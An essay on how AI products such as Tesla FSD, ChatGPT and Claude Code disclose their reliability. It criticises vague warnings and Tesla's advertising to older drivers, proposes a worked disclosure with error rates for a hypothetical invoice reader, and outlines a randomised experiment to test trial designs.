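The pop-up at the start of Tesla's spring 2024 trial warned that FSD "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". In 2025, a line under ChatGPT's message box said that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The coding agent Claude Code showed a similar note when people first opened it, advising them to review its responses, especially when running code. None of these notices gave a failure rate.

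All three are true, but they would be just as true of a system that fails once in ten tasks as of one that fails once in ten million. They may keep people alert, but they can't correct a mistaken belief about reliability. They differ more in placement than in wording. A driver sees the pop-up once, while the line under the message box is always there, so it is easy to stop noticing. Claude Code also asks for permission before each action by default, which gives a new user a reason to think about each one.

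Companies publish figures elsewhere, but a new user would struggle to apply them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than an earlier model, but a user can't tell from that whether to expect a false claim in one answer in five or one in five hundred. Tesla has released a dataset from its own testing in Europe and North America, according to Reuters. Emails obtained by Reuters show that since late 2024 Tesla has also pressed the Dutch vehicle regulator to keep documents about its safety review of FSD secret.

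### Advertising to older drivers

Advertising can weaken the effect of a notice. In March 2026, Tesla reposted a video of an 87-year-old trying FSD and commented that it "can give you back your freedom". In July, it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses FSD to run errands and visit her family. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, contrasts these posts with the warning on Tesla's support page that none of the features can replace an attentive driver. Landymore (2026), in *Elderly People Who Can’t Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas*, reports that Tesla also endorsed a video in which a 71-year-old owner says his eyes are getting bad.

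Many old people drive well and could supervise a car, but people who want FSD because of poor eyesight or slow reactions will also be worse at catching its mistakes. Two personal injury lawyers made this point to Osmonbekov. Lawyers who bring such cases have an interest in the matter, but the reasoning holds.

Older drivers and FSD may both be weak at traffic signals. Osmonbekov cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. US safety regulators are investigating FSD for running red lights, an investigation that began with six reports of crashes. It is unknown how often older owners rely on FSD in this way. Johnathon Ehsani, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins, said "We know nothing" about how people are using these cars (quoted by Landymore).

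Birsen Donmez, an engineering professor, said in the same article that older people don't know the systems' limits. Her experiment with DeGuzman found that teaching people the limits worked no better than stressing their responsibility. Neither approach would be enough for someone who is willing to supervise but can't see well enough to do it. An honest advertisement would have to add that the system is only for people who could drive safely without it.

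### A disclosure for the invoice reader

A more useful notice would contain what a short trial can't reveal. Suppose the company that makes the bookkeeper's invoice reader tests it on 2,000 invoices from 40 small firms. It selects the invoices before seeing any results, so it can't leave out the failures. The reader gets 75 of the 1,500 printed invoices wrong and 325 of the 500 handwritten ones. The company also asks experienced bookkeepers to check a sample of the output at their normal pace, and they overlook seven in ten of the wrong tax codes. Everyone who starts a trial then sees this:

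| What the user sees | Mistake it addresses | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong entries: 5 in every 100 printed invoices, 65 in every 100 handwritten ones." | Taking a short flawless run as proof of high reliability | Tested with gambles; inferred for AI |
| "Tested on clear scans from small firms. Not tested on phone photos or foreign invoices." | Assuming that the trial covers every kind of task | A similar message tested with drivers; inferred here |
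| "Wrong tax codes are easy to miss. Our testers missed 7 in 10. Try to find them in these ten entries, then see the answers." | Counting unnoticed errors as successes | Practice tested with another kind of aid; inferred here |
| "Version 4.2, tested in October 2026." | Applying an old impression to a new version | Inferred |
| After an update: "The reader has changed. Check ten invoices of each kind again." | Keeping an outdated belief, or staying away after a bad start | Inferred |

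The evidence for the first item comes from Hertwig and colleagues, whose students took a risky gamble half as often when they read the odds as when they learned them by pressing buttons. But each student had only the odds or only the experience, while a trial user has both. Someone who reads "5 in 100" and then sees fifty good results may stop believing the figure, much as Beggiato's drivers forgot about problems they had been warned of but never met on the road.

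The closest evidence for the second item is that drivers given the cautious introduction were much more likely to know that the car ignores vehicles alongside it. The third item includes practice because a warning alone did little to prepare the students in Bahner and colleagues' study for the first fault that the aid missed. The last two items follow from findings that impressions carry over and that people who quit stop learning, but nobody seems to have tested such prompts.

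With these figures, the bookkeeper can decide which invoices to check. Of 500 invoices a month, about 375 are printed and 125 handwritten, so the reader will get about 19 printed and 81 handwritten invoices wrong. Checking the 125 handwritten invoices would cover about 81 of those 100 errors, compared with about 25 for 125 invoices chosen at random.

The disclosure should also keep the bookkeeper from becoming overconfident after an afternoon of correct readings. If the company's 1,500 printed invoices resemble the firm's own, twelve more correct readings raise the estimated accuracy on printed invoices only from 95.0% to 95.04%.

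Carmakers are better placed than their customers to measure reliability. At 1,000 miles a month per car, one driver takes two and a half years to cover 30,000 miles, while a thousand cars together cover that distance in about a day. UNECE's regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, and it defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that injures someone or sets off an airbag.

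A count of collisions would make a poor disclosure because attentive drivers prevent many that the system would have caused. A trial user needs to know how often drivers had to step in, so someone would have to separate the necessary takeovers from those that drivers made out of nervousness.

### Reasons to doubt that disclosure works

People click through notices without reading them, and even those who read a notice may not act on it. Most of the students Bahner warned did not. A company could repeat the information when it matters, for instance by marking each handwritten invoice as the software processes it. But people get used to reminders too, as the new Autopilot users in the IIHS study did.

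Most drivers took Greatbatch and colleagues' optional in-car lessons, which is some encouraging evidence that people are willing to learn. However, these drivers were taking part in a study and had a long drive to fit the lessons into.

Average reliability figures hide differences between tasks, which is a more basic problem. Separate figures for printed and handwritten invoices solve this for an invoice reader, because it does only one job. A chatbot does thousands, so an accurate list of figures would be too long to read.

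Even for a single task, the success rate depends on who is using the system. In Anthropic's data, novices' coding sessions succeeded less often than other people's, so publishing the overall rate would lead novices to expect too much. For chatbots, it may be better to show a few examples of tasks where the model does surprisingly badly than to give an average.

Figures also go out of date quickly. Someone who relied on the old ChatGPT voice mode's score on difficult science questions would underestimate its replacement by 39 points. An undated disclosure could therefore do more harm than no disclosure. The company can easily rerun a test of 2,000 invoices with every release because it already knows the right answers. Testing whether bookkeepers notice the errors takes people's time, so that part of the disclosure would probably be updated later.

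Warnings can also put people off a useful product. Suppose it takes two minutes to enter an invoice by hand and 30 seconds to check an entry. Entering all 500 by hand takes almost 17 hours a month. If the bookkeeper uses the reader only for printed invoices, checks every entry and retypes the 19 wrong ones, the whole job takes about eight hours. A bookkeeper who saw only "20 wrong in every 100" and gave up would spend nearly nine more hours a month on the job. This is a good reason to state where the system works well as prominently as where it fails.

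Disclosure should discourage some people, such as drivers who can't see well enough to supervise. But caution can leave some of them without a way to get around because, as Landymore points out, many older Americans have poor public transport and nobody to drive them.

### How to test trial designs

Researchers could settle much of this with a randomised experiment on real trials. For example, the invoice company could randomly assign each firm that signs up to one of four versions of the trial: one with no notice, one with a single line saying that AI can make mistakes, one with the disclosure but no practice entries, and one with the full disclosure.

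Within each group, half the firms would use the invoice reader described above, and half would use a better one that reads 90% of handwritten invoices correctly, with the disclosure's figures changed to match. Without this step, researchers couldn't tell whether the disclosure made users' estimates more accurate or just made users more cautious. A notice that lowered everyone's estimate by ten points would look helpful when users overrated the invoice reader and harmful when they didn't.

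Before the trial, at the end of it and three months later, researchers would ask each bookkeeper how many of the next 100 printed invoices the invoice reader will get right, and how many of the next 100 handwritten ones. They would subtract the true numbers from these estimates to get the errors. The software would record which entries the bookkeepers check, how long they spend and how many mistakes they leave in. A separate team would correct those mistakes before anyone relied on the accounts, but would not show the bookkeepers the corrections until the study was over, because ordinary trials don't give users that feedback.

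The researchers would also have to pay people to answer the later questions, including those who had stopped using the reader. Otherwise they would lose track of the users who had a bad start, as Tolmeijer and colleagues probably did to some extent. After the trial, the company could improve the reader and send the prompt to reassess to a random half of all users, including those who had left.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 firms per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Detecting a five-point difference in a notice's effect on the two readers would take about four times as many firms.

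If the one-line warning worked as well as the full disclosure, companies would have little reason to collect the figures for their users' sake. If the disclosure improved people's estimates but they still checked the wrong entries, the next thing to try would be changing the software, for example by having it hold handwritten invoices until someone has checked them.

Carmakers could randomise the notice and the first lesson among trial users with the same software, then compare how many times drivers expect to need to take over with how many times they actually need to. They couldn't ethically give some drivers a worse system on public roads, but researchers could vary the system's reliability in a simulator, where a driver who trusts it too much comes to no harm.
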